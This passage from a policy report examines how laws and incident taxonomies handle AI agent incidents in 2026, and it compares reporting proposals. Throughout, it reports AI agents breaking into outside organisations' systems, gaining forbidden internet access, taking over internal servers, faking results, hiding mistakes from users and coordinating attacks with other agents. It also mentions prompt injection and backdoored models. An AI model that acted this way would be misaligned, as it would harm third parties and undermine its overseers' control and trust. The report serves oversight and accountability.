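The American and European laws have nearly opposite weaknesses. In California and Illinois, the duty to report applies even to models that are not on the market, and the report must indicate whether the incident involved internal use. A prototype like OpenAI's is therefore covered if it took enough computing power to train, but almost no incident causes enough harm to qualify. The EU has a lower threshold for harm but may exempt the internal tests in which many of the known incidents occurred.

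Even the American laws may not cover a model early in its training. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a model partway through its first training run may not have reached that figure yet. Later training is less of a problem, because the developer must also count the operations used to train the original model. The gap is probably small for now, since agents capable of breaking into companies usually come from models that have finished their initial training.

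Large developers in both states must also send the authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Illinois, these are due every three months by default. Officials could use the summaries to spot a pattern before it causes serious harm. But they are not incident reports, and a developer that did not understand its own warnings, as happened at OpenAI, would have trouble including those warnings in a summary.

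### Reports the public never sees

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Illinois has a similar exemption. The public gets a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, and officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials will have difficulty making the summary both anonymous and useful. A detailed description of one breach would identify the company to anyone who follows the news, but other developers would learn almost nothing from a total count of incidents.

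A developer may be more candid about a flaw if the report is confidential and attackers cannot read it. Officials can still pass the report to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government. But the public cannot tell whether a developer reported an incident, reported it late or decided that it did not qualify. In Europe, Commission spokesmen confirmed that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and did not formally report RubyGems. If officials routinely confirmed whether a report exists, they would reveal few secrets and make it much easier to check how developers interpret the law.

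The reports may also be too thin to help officials much. California's required fields cover only about two of the eight questions a complete account should address, namely what the system did and when. They omit the affected organisations, the safeguards in use, the cause and the repairs. The EU's code covers considerably more, including the chain of events, the harm, the people affected and a root cause analysis. Developers can volunteer the same details in California, but the law does not require them.

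California and Illinois also do not require a developer to correct a report that turns out to be wrong. A developer that learns more "may file an amended report". If the laws had applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have reported what it knew in July and left out the May and June events that it disclosed in August. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That rule would be hard to use against OpenAI's misleading sentence about who discovered the breach, because the sentence concerned one intrusion rather than catastrophic risk in general.

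The incident rules in California, Illinois and Article 55 of the AI Act require developers to inform authorities, but not the organisation whose systems an agent entered. California and Illinois add a 24-hour deadline when people are in imminent danger, but that warning also goes to an authority, such as the police. OpenAI could have complied with all these rules without sending its September email to Services Australia.

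Affected organisations also have limited ways to complain in the EU. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a provider's model have their own channel, and employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower channel. A wiki moderator whose site had attracted an unknown developer's agents would not qualify for either channel, and could write to the AI Office only without a special procedure.

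GovAI's account of how the public learned about the recent incidents does not include reports required by law. This is partly by design, since the reports are confidential, but it also means there is little public evidence so far that the reporting laws have revealed anything that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

The fines may not change developers' decisions much in the United States. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for fines in California and Illinois, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue for any company that could face it. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A security executive quoted by Help Net Security expects the AI Office to issue more corrective orders than large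 fines in its first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

The state laws allow federal reporting standards to replace their own. California can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. In principle this could include the US agencies' voluntary guidance of October 2026. A developer that chose to follow the federal standards would violate state law if it then failed to meet them, so voluntary guidance could become binding on companies that opted into it. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

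### Other duties to report

Illinois' law states that its duties come on top of those in other laws, and some of those, most obviously data-breach laws, could fill part of the gap. Under the EU's general privacy law, an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face was the organisation that controlled the data. The developer's duties are less certain, since its agent may have copied the data to the developer's servers without anyone at the company wanting it. American states have their own breach laws, which also mostly place the duty on whoever held the data.

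Critical-infrastructure rules have a similar structure. Under a 2022 US law, operators of services such as power, water and hospitals would have to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours once the agency issues a final rule. It missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so. With the rule in place, the government would learn of an agent's attack on a hospital even if the developer never did. But the hospital would describe an unknown intruder, as Hugging Face did on 16 July, and someone would still have to link the report to the developer.

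Securities law differs in that it can require a developer to disclose an incident publicly. A company listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This requirement applies to Meta and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private in the summer of 2026. The rule mainly concerns attacks on a company's own systems. An agent's takeover of an internal server could qualify, but if the agent broke into someone else's network, the developer might have to report it only because of the resulting lawsuits or loss of business.

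A developer that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, which describes the main risks to its business. Investors can sue if the statement leaves out something material. The developer also takes a legal risk if it describes an incident that has already occurred as only a possibility. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when the company knew that intruders had already broken into its systems.

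## Incident taxonomies and the case for a common one

Any duty to report incidents requires someone to decide what counts as one. In 2026 journalists, researchers and companies decided this in different ways, and their published totals ranged from three to tens of thousands.

The lowest figures came from the press. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* lists a handful of notable events since the Hugging Face breach. One entry is OpenAI's decision to delay a model, which is not an incident, and another covers three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in May. Digital Trends' *Once again, OpenAI and Anthropic AI models are going rogue* counted "three separate incidents" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it describes at least four, and one of its headings attributes 17 incidents to a single model.

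According to The Decoder, METR's 44 cases come from its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The total therefore predates every breach that developers disclosed that summer. It also includes cases in which agents faked results without touching anyone else's systems. In TechRadar, Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who counted roughly 30 accounts from four developers, puts his own tally at more than 80 cases. The extra cases presumably include some that outsiders found or that other companies disclosed.

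On 26 September Axios reported that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the article as calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew. Some of these possible incidents will probably turn out to be harmless, or to be duplicate records of the same event.

| Total | Who counted | What one unit is | Main limit |
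|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Digital Trends | Apparently one disclosure or test | Hides the number of victims and actions |
| A handful | Boston 25 News | A notable announcement | Depends on what makes news |
| About 30 | Parnes, from developers' accounts | A published account of agents acting without permission in training or testing | Covers only what four developers disclosed |
| 44 | METR | A case of an agent deliberately acting against its user's intentions | Ends before the summer of 2026 |
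| 59 | Manifold Security | A publicly reported case of an agent taking harmful, unintended action | Excludes unpublished cases |
| More than 80 | Parnes, own tally | A case that he judges to be an incident | Depends on one person's judgement |
| Tens of thousands | Axios | An episode under investigation | Mostly unconfirmed |

Each of these totals counts something different, so they do not contradict each other and cannot show a trend. Someone who read about METR's 44 cases in July and Parnes' 30 in December might think the problem had shrunk, but Parnes counted only developers' announcements.

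### What a taxonomy has to record

An incident taxonomy is a fixed set of categories and fields for describing incidents so that people can compare and count them. Its most basic choice is what to count as one incident. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of the runs, and the institute listed 19 such actions, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The institute's security team declared one incident. All three counts are correct, so a writer can choose the one that best alarms or reassures readers.

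Because the institute published the number of runs, outsiders can calculate that about 8% of them went wrong. The totals in the table come without the number of runs for each model, so outsiders can't judge whether Claude Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions, was more likely to take such actions than the other models.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. At OpenAI, agents gained forbidden internet access in May, took over an internal server in June and broke into Hugging Face in July. These events could count as one incident or three. If each had its own number and a link to a parent incident, readers could count either way.

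A taxonomy also needs a field for the AI's role, since the theft of a model calls for different responders than a theft carried out by one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* sorts existing schemes by whether they classify incidents by cause or by harm. A taxonomy needs separate fields for these, because the same cause can have very different results. For example, a model that mistakes a live website for a practice copy might send a few incomplete forms, as one did at the State Department, or it might delete someone's records.

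Severity is a judgement about how bad the harm was or could have been. Services Australia's staff rated the impact of the flaw in the Medicare portal as low, while the prime minister told OpenAI of his "extreme concern", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Both reactions make sense, because the staff were assessing a flaw in a portal that held mostly statistics, and the prime minister was responding to an AI agent in a government system and the long silence afterwards. Scoring actual and potential harm separately would show this difference better than a single number.

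Knowing whether the model was in training, testing, internal use or public release during the incident helps readers judge whether they could encounter the same model. The stage can also affect whether EU law requires a report.

Fewer schemes record how certain the details of an incident are. *Incident Investigations*, published by the research lab Transluce, collects cases of agent activity that people have noticed on the public internet. One entry describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers, with the model and operator unknown. Another describes models that tried to get around website restrictions, but does not establish that any succeeded. A database with no field for confidence would have to leave such cases out or list them alongside the Hugging Face breach as if they were equally certain.

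### Existing schemes

The AI Incident Database groups public reports about AI failures into incidents, which can be labelled using several taxonomies. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened and includes a judgement of how autonomous the system was (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). It also separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, how it worked and what may have caused it to fail, with the reasons for each label.

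The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the same database's records by cause and by type of risk. Its causal labels show whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system was deployed. Another repository, AIAAIC, accepts controversies as well as incidents, so a system can appear there because people objected to it.

These collections rely mainly on public information and are hard to combine. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 979 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC to study agents, and found only 29 duplicates between the two. Either the two collections mostly record different events, or it is often hard to tell that two records describe the same event.

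The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The framework is better suited to official reports than the OECD's own incident monitor, which groups news articles, because a reporting company can provide details that journalists don't have.

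MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, classifies attackers' techniques. Its ATT&CK catalogue covers those used to break into ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. These catalogues help security teams recognise the next attack, but they are not designed to measure how much harm an incident did.

Cybersecurity, an older field, has approached the same task. A white paper from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposes 16 categories of data for each cyber incident. The first is a short label for the type of incident, such as ransomware, and technical details go elsewhere. Other categories cover the security practices the organisation already had and the dates when it detected the incident and brought it under control. Keeping the label separate from the details is sensible because analysts can later change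 the label without losing the facts.

Newer schemes focus on agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* links every record within its scope to one or more items on a list of agent security threats from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. It marks records that the list does not cover. According to its comparison, none of the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker requires this sort of information about how an agent failed.

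*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts failures in how people and agents work together. It built its categories from the 695 incidents left after screening. None of the 23 further cases it checked needed a new category, but if those cases were a random sample, about one in eight other incidents could still need one. The study found incidents by searching for the names of agent products, a tag for agents and words in titles, so it could easily have missed incidents involving internal prototypes.

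### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, set out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

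The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's limits. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use. The agencies distinguish control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, but an agent can also cause a control incident by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

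The word "implicit" is useful because no operator can list every forbidden act. For example, Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent a false police tip had not mentioned forms. However, a developer could deny that an implicit limit existed. "Significant" also leaves room for judgement. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work and meanwhile ask organisations to establish their own, which could leave two developers with scales that nobody can compare.

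Under the guidance, a near miss is an event that did not result in a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. OpenAI's technical report contains a plausible example. OpenAI says that on 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet and failed. Someone could still argue that the attempt itself broke a limit.

Other organisations use the term more loosely. In a security update, METR (2026) called the theft of one of its access keys and a later probe of its systems "incidents" and, a few sentences later, "near-misses". The thieves used a substantial amount of METR's credits, so the theft would not be a near miss under any definition that distinguishes near misses from incidents.

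Under the most disputed part of the guidance, an agent's action is "uninstructed" only if neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. A footnote applies this to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and to models that someone has deliberately backdoored. The agencies regard the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

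The exclusion makes sense because an agent that obeys an attacker needs a different fix from one that goes astray by itself, and a count that mixed the two would be a poor measure of the agents' own tendencies. But Parnes objects to it, and the BeyondTrust expert reasonably argued that investigators often cannot tell the two apart at first. The distinction also matters little to an affected third party, which has the same damage to repair in either case.

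The exclusion is harder to apply when agents influence each other. In the UK institute's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used credentials it had left behind. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack that others had started and discussed on a message board. The definition does not specify whether one agent can be an "adversarial source" for another. If it can, a developer might argue that only the first few agents caused the incident and that the later ones were following instructions. It makes more sense to treat the whole group as the source of the incident, which the definition allows because it refers to "one or more" agents.

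The last three practices concern reporting. The request to notify affected parties extends beyond an agent's final target, so it would have covered Modal's customer and the user at Organization 1. According to National Law Review, a developer should also share lessons with its suppliers, such as testing and infrastructure companies.

A developer notifying government should first meet its legal duties, including any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. After that, the agencies invite it to send information about control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and its counterpart at the NSA. They want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it compromised. This request is useful because a list of compromised servers would not show that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

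The request to inform the public "as early as feasible", in The Vanguard USA's wording, is much weaker than a deadline. A developer could stay silent for six weeks and then claim that earlier disclosure wasn't feasible.

Two of the other practices address problems that arose in the summer. The agencies ask developers to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The moderator of the German-language wiki could have used one if they knew whose agents were editing the site. The agencies also ask investigators to check key facts with people and with AI models from outside the family that caused the incident. METR's investigators did not do this when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which Sol had taken part.

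### Four events under five schemes

The table applies five schemes to the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's visa applications, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the leak of OpenCode users' access keys. The OpenCode leak began on 17 October, according to Lebanon 24. Unauthorised charges followed, which suggests someone stole the keys, though it is unclear how. "NIST's draft categories" are the two that Raunak and Cihon proposed in May 2026: attacks on AI, and harm from its misuse or malfunction. The entries are based on each scheme's definitions and involve judgement.

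| Scheme | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | GTG-1002 | OpenCode leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft categories | Both: a malfunction, and an attack on AI infrastructure | Malfunction, if there was harm | Misuse | Attack on AI |
| October guidance | Control incident | Control incident, if "significant" | No place: people directed the agents | No place: no sign that an agent acted by itself |
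| OECD | Incident if repair costs count as harm to property, otherwise a hazard | Hazard at most | Probably an incident | Unclear: the harm may not come from an AI system |
| MIT causal labels | AI; intent arguable; deployment stage mixed | AI; probably unintentional; during testing | Human; intentional; after deployment | Probably human and intentional; after deployment |
| MITRE ATLAS | Partly: techniques may fit, but no human attacker | No place: nobody attacked | Partly: covers manipulation of the model, not the break-ins | Depends on how the keys leaked |

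The Hugging Face breach is the hardest to put in a single category. NIST's draft gives examples of malfunctions, including cheating on a goal, and of attacks, including the compromise of infrastructure that serves AI models. The breach involved both. NIST is considering a two-part update of its main incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part for misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The October guidance covers uninstructed agents separately. Someone responding to a breach like the one in July might have to consult all three texts, and three offices could each count the same breach.

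MIT's labels for intent and timing are hard to apply to the breach. A coder who considers what OpenAI wanted would call it unintentional, while one who considers what the agents were trying to do could call it intentional. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in the month of the attack, but OpenAI was running it in an internal test, so neither "before deployment" nor "after deployment" describes the timing well.

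The October guidance does not cover GTG-1002 because the agencies chose a narrower subject. A yearly total of control incidents would omit it, so officials should not present such a total as a measure of all harm from AI agents.

The visa applications fit the October guidance best. A scheme based on harm would rank them near the bottom or leave them out, since the State Department processed none and nobody was hurt. They still show how a capable model can behave when a practice page fails to load. The OpenCode leak raises the opposite problem, because it cost people money but may reveal little about AI. If the keys leaked through an ordinary software flaw, an AI company suffered a breach that could have happened to any company. NIST's draft includes the leak because the draft's definition covers information stored on AI systems.

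### The case for a common standard

A common scheme would help officials recognise when separate reports concern the same problem. CISA has revised its online cyber incident form for this purpose, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). The form uses terms from ATT&CK so analysts can compare what different organisations saw, find attacks that belong to one campaign and warn other likely targets. CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete. Investigating an AI agent takes far longer, but that estimate suggests a structured first report need not be a heavy burden.

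In 2026, a standard field for the testing contractor might have been enough to expose a pattern. Anthropic disclosed its Irregular cases on 30 July. In early August, OpenAI reported that one of its models had hacked a real website after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access, and on 5 August Meta disclosed a similar case. Irregular also ran the tests behind the Gemini cases that Google confirmed on 18 September. An office that received the first reports with Irregular named in that field could have asked it in August which other clients were affected. The victims would then have had a better chance of learning about the intrusions early.

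Common categories would also make counts more comparable between developers and from year to year, but they standardize only the definition of an incident. A more thorough search finds more incidents, so to make trends useful, developers would also need to report the number of runs and some measure of how thoroughly they searched.

OpenAI supports common reporting standards. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told journalists in October that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear about an incident, while others want to know immediately. He backed legislation or regulation and eventually international standards, but OpenAI did not commit to a deadline, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI has a financial interest in a common standard, because a global company saves money by following a single one and would save even more if it were weak. But the problem Lehane describes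 is real. Participants in a NIST workshop in May also discussed common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Governments could use the same definitions but set different reporting thresholds. On a common five-level scale of harm, for example, California could require reports at level four and above, and the EU at level two and above. A developer would assess an incident once, and officials in each place would know what the other required. The October definitions are already published, so they may also spread through contracts and insurance forms without any new law, as National Law Review expects.

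### Categories that may come too early

The main argument for waiting to adopt a common taxonomy is that nobody yet knows which categories will matter. OpenAI has admitted that its agents' behaviour does not fit its existing safety and security categories. The 27 June alert may illustrate the difficulty, because responders found a misbehaving test rather than a human attacker and let the test continue. OpenAI's August technical report left the handling of "alignment incidents" to a separate review.

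Research on remedies suggests how quickly a classification scheme can become outdated. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) labelled responses to AI incidents, starting from an existing list of measures. Its 6,893 records received 23,994 labels, of which 9,629, or 40%, belonged to subcategories that the earlier list lacked. Anyone using only the old list would have had to misfile those responses or put them under "other". Remedies may change faster than types of incident, so this is only indirect evidence about incident taxonomies.

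A standard should require reports to record the facts, such as which systems an agent reached and what it did there, separately from the assigned category, so that analysts can reclassify old reports when the categories change. The scheme also needs version numbers and a way to mark events that fit no category, as *The Agent Incident Registry* has. If many reports carry that mark, the categories need revision.

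Another approach defines incidents without fixed categories. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, explaining why the system is acceptably safe. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that document. If a developer claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, any escape would be an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

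Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains the appeal of this definition by comparison with cybersecurity, where a narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one creates needless work, and a complicated one gives the attacker more time while staff decide whether it applies. But incident counts under the proposal would be hard to compare, because a developer that claimed little in its safety case would have few incidents. The proposal also requires a safety case only before public release. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the attacking in July, so there might have been no claim for the breach to weaken.

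### Whether coders agree

A shared taxonomy is of little use if two people put the same incident in different categories. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

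Agreement can be very high when the subject is narrow. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services by four broad root causes, such as infrastructure or model configuration. On 31 incidents they reached a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1). They had a shared rulebook, which the researchers had improved after an earlier round exposed disagreements.

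*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between its author and an outside engineer on 20 incidents in six classes. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could still be about 86%. The engineer flagged several cases as borderline. Both coders classified two cases of false legal information by consequence, but an error by a self-driving car by cause. Two people can share an intuition about which to use even when the rules do not say, but a third coder might not share it.

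The results are weaker for more varied incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 AI incidents involving children and had coders independently classify a random sample of 150. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This study is probably the best guide to a general taxonomy, since its sample was larger and its incidents less alike. The difference in agreement makes sense, because public accounts often show who was hurt, but identifying the cause may require records that only the developer has.

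AI models can classify incidents faster, but they do not remove the disagreement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models each sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or mark them as outside the scheme. The models did not reach a common answer for some incidents, and even when models agree, they may have made the same mistake. The analysis also treats its results for harms described in news reports as less reliable than those for security flaws.

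These results support a standard with detailed rules and worked examples, and more caution in classifying causes than harms. Publishing each coder's original label would also help identify categories that coders often disagree on, which probably need clearer definitions. Disagreement is not a good reason to have no standard, because coders would still disagree without one and nobody could measure by how much.

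### Gaming the severity score

If high severity levels brought deadlines, publicity or fines, developers would have an incentive to choose low ones, and they could do so without lying. A company could score each of 20 small actions separately so that none reached the threshold, or score only proven harm while its logs were incomplete. It could also choose a flattering cause, perhaps in good faith, as Anthropic may have done when it first attributed its July incidents mainly to an operational failure.

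A standard could tie severity levels to facts that others can check, which would make it harder for developers to understate an incident's severity. "An agent gained administrator control of an outside organisation's server" leaves less room for interpretation than "moderate impact". The affected third party could score the incident too, and officials could investigate when the two scores differ widely. Officials could also compare a developer's scores with those of outside investigators on a random sample of incidents. If the developer's scores were consistently lower, officials could stop relying on its judgement of which incidents are serious enough to report.

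## Proposals for mandatory and standardised reporting

Four sets of proposals for better incident reporting appeared between September and November 2026, while the White House began planning its own reporting process. GovAI, an AI policy institute, published seven recommendations on 18 September. In October, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argued for covering more than the largest models. On 10 November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its Rapid Review of the Medicare breach and announced plans for a law. On the same day, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a report by Singer and colleagues on California's law.

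*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine incident reporting systems from safety-critical industries by features such as who files and receives reports, how authorities enforce the duty to report and what happens after a report is filed. The table compares the proposals on the main choices that any reporting system has to make. It omits the Carnegie report, which is mostly about how to implement an existing California law.

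| Choice | GovAI | Citizens and Technology Lab | Australian government | White House task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Near misses too, and events in training, testing and internal use | An agent's autonomy, tools and setting, not only the model's size | "Incidents", not yet defined | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues |
| Who receives it | No change recommended | New York State | The government; a new regulator enforces the duty | Federal officials |
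| How fast | "Early", with no set deadline | No deadline | "Rapidly" | "Immediately" |
| Follow-up | Repair plans, with later checks | A standard for analysis after incidents | Not specified | Prompt remedy of any harm |
| What becomes public | Lessons go to the whole industry | Not specified | Developers' safety frameworks | Not specified |
| What protects the reporter | A trial of safe harbour | No legal protection, but cheaper reporting | Under study | Temporary relief, but accounts differ on who would get it |
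| Who investigates | Independent investigators in serious cases | Not specified, but with rules on conflicts of interest | Not specified | Not specified; outside auditors would check controls |

### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Opponents of a legal duty can point out that developers already disclose a good deal. OpenAI published its "preliminary findings" on the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, partly to help defenders, according to a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The six incident reports it released in September included cases of models hiding mistakes from users and writing instructions for future versions of themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although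 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear.

OpenAI described the September reports as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knew about, and it acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company said it had not disclosed the German-language wiki case because the case was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Both reasons may be sincere, but OpenAI was applying its own test of what deserved a report, and nobody outside could dispute its decision while the case was secret. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News, for *'Literally terrifying'*, that "we're relying on the goodwill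 of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

The main advantage of mandatory reporting is that it removes developers' choice over whether to disclose incidents they know about. Under a voluntary system, a developer that discloses an incident gets bad press it might have avoided by staying quiet. Voluntary disclosure has produced most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents, but depending on it would be risky as competition and stock market listings give developers more reason to stay quiet. A legal duty still cannot reveal incidents that nobody has detected, and there is little evidence so far that the existing duties have revealed much.

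### What triggers a report

GovAI recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened in tests, so a law limited to released models would not cover them. Requiring reports only of serious harm would also leave out earlier warning signs.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point in the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

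Regulators can receive few reports if the reporting threshold is too high, as happened under British cybersecurity rules. Since 2018, operators of services such as power and water have had to report incidents that significantly disrupt the service. An intruder who gets in and waits causes no disruption, so the operator need not report the intrusion. In November 2025, the government introduced a bill to add incidents that could have a significant impact. California's incident definition has a similar weakness, because it depends mainly on harm that has already happened.

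It is hard to decide which events should count as near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes any event that "could have but did not ultimately result in harm", which could cover an enormous number of test runs. The US agencies use a narrower test that requires a foreseeable or imminent risk. A rule could narrow this further by listing examples, such as an agent that gets unauthorised internet access or administrator rights. Both happened at OpenAI before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

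Matias and Zhang want to widen reporting to the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI. They argue that laws covering only models trained with a great deal of money or computing power cannot account for agents, because an agent's risk also depends on how independently it works, what tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer seeing what it does, so a reporting duty on the developer alone would miss any incident that followed.

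A fixed computing threshold will become outdated as smaller models improve. It still makes sense to start with the largest developers, because most of the known incidents came from their tests and they hold the records. Extending the full reporting duty to every business that uses an agent would increase the number of organisations reporting from a handful to many thousands. Those businesses could file a much shorter report, limited to what the agent did, which model it used and whom it affected.

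### Who receives the reports

Soon after the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before publishing reports in a searchable database, and they send alerts about urgent hazards.

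The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. Flying has become much safer, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the reports. For example, the FAA also ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which directly addressed the cause of the TWA crash. The database can't show whether a problem is becoming more common, because people choose what to report. The programme has most clearly succeeded in persuading people to describe errors that nobody else would have known about.

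Much of aviation's anonymous incident reporting would not carry over to AI. One pilot among hundreds of thousands is hard to identify, but there are only a few frontier developers, so a detail such as a test's name could identify the company. Pilots report personally, usually from first-hand knowledge, whereas a company's lawyers would probably edit its report. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while an AI agent mostly endangers other people's systems. Airlines can share a lesson about a confusing chart without revealing anything valuable to a competitor, but a developer's account of why an agent misbehaved may include details of its training methods.

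Aviation's separation of learning from punishment is still useful. A body without enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses, while a regulator received those of serious incidents. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) used examples from other sectors to argue for such a mix of mandatory and voluntary channels, with another for the general public. Employees could also report near misses confidentially, which would be closer to the aviation model than company reporting. For instance, an engineer who had seen the alert of 27 June could have described it without waiting for colleagues to agree on what it meant.

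Whoever receives incident reports needs enough staff to read them. The US government's AI centre, which is supposed to receive voluntary reports under the October guidance, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could alter the centre's findings, and developers deciding whether to admit a mistake might share that worry.

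The volume of possible incidents is a good argument for sorting reports and funding such an office, but a weak one for leaving out near misses. Opponents of broader reporting can fairly say that the office would be overwhelmed. Few companies would report, but they were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents by late September. Reading 20,000 reports at an hour each would take about 11 analysts a full year. Periodic lists of near misses would reduce that load, especially if developers grouped repeated events. Singer and colleagues regard the sorting of incident information as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk.

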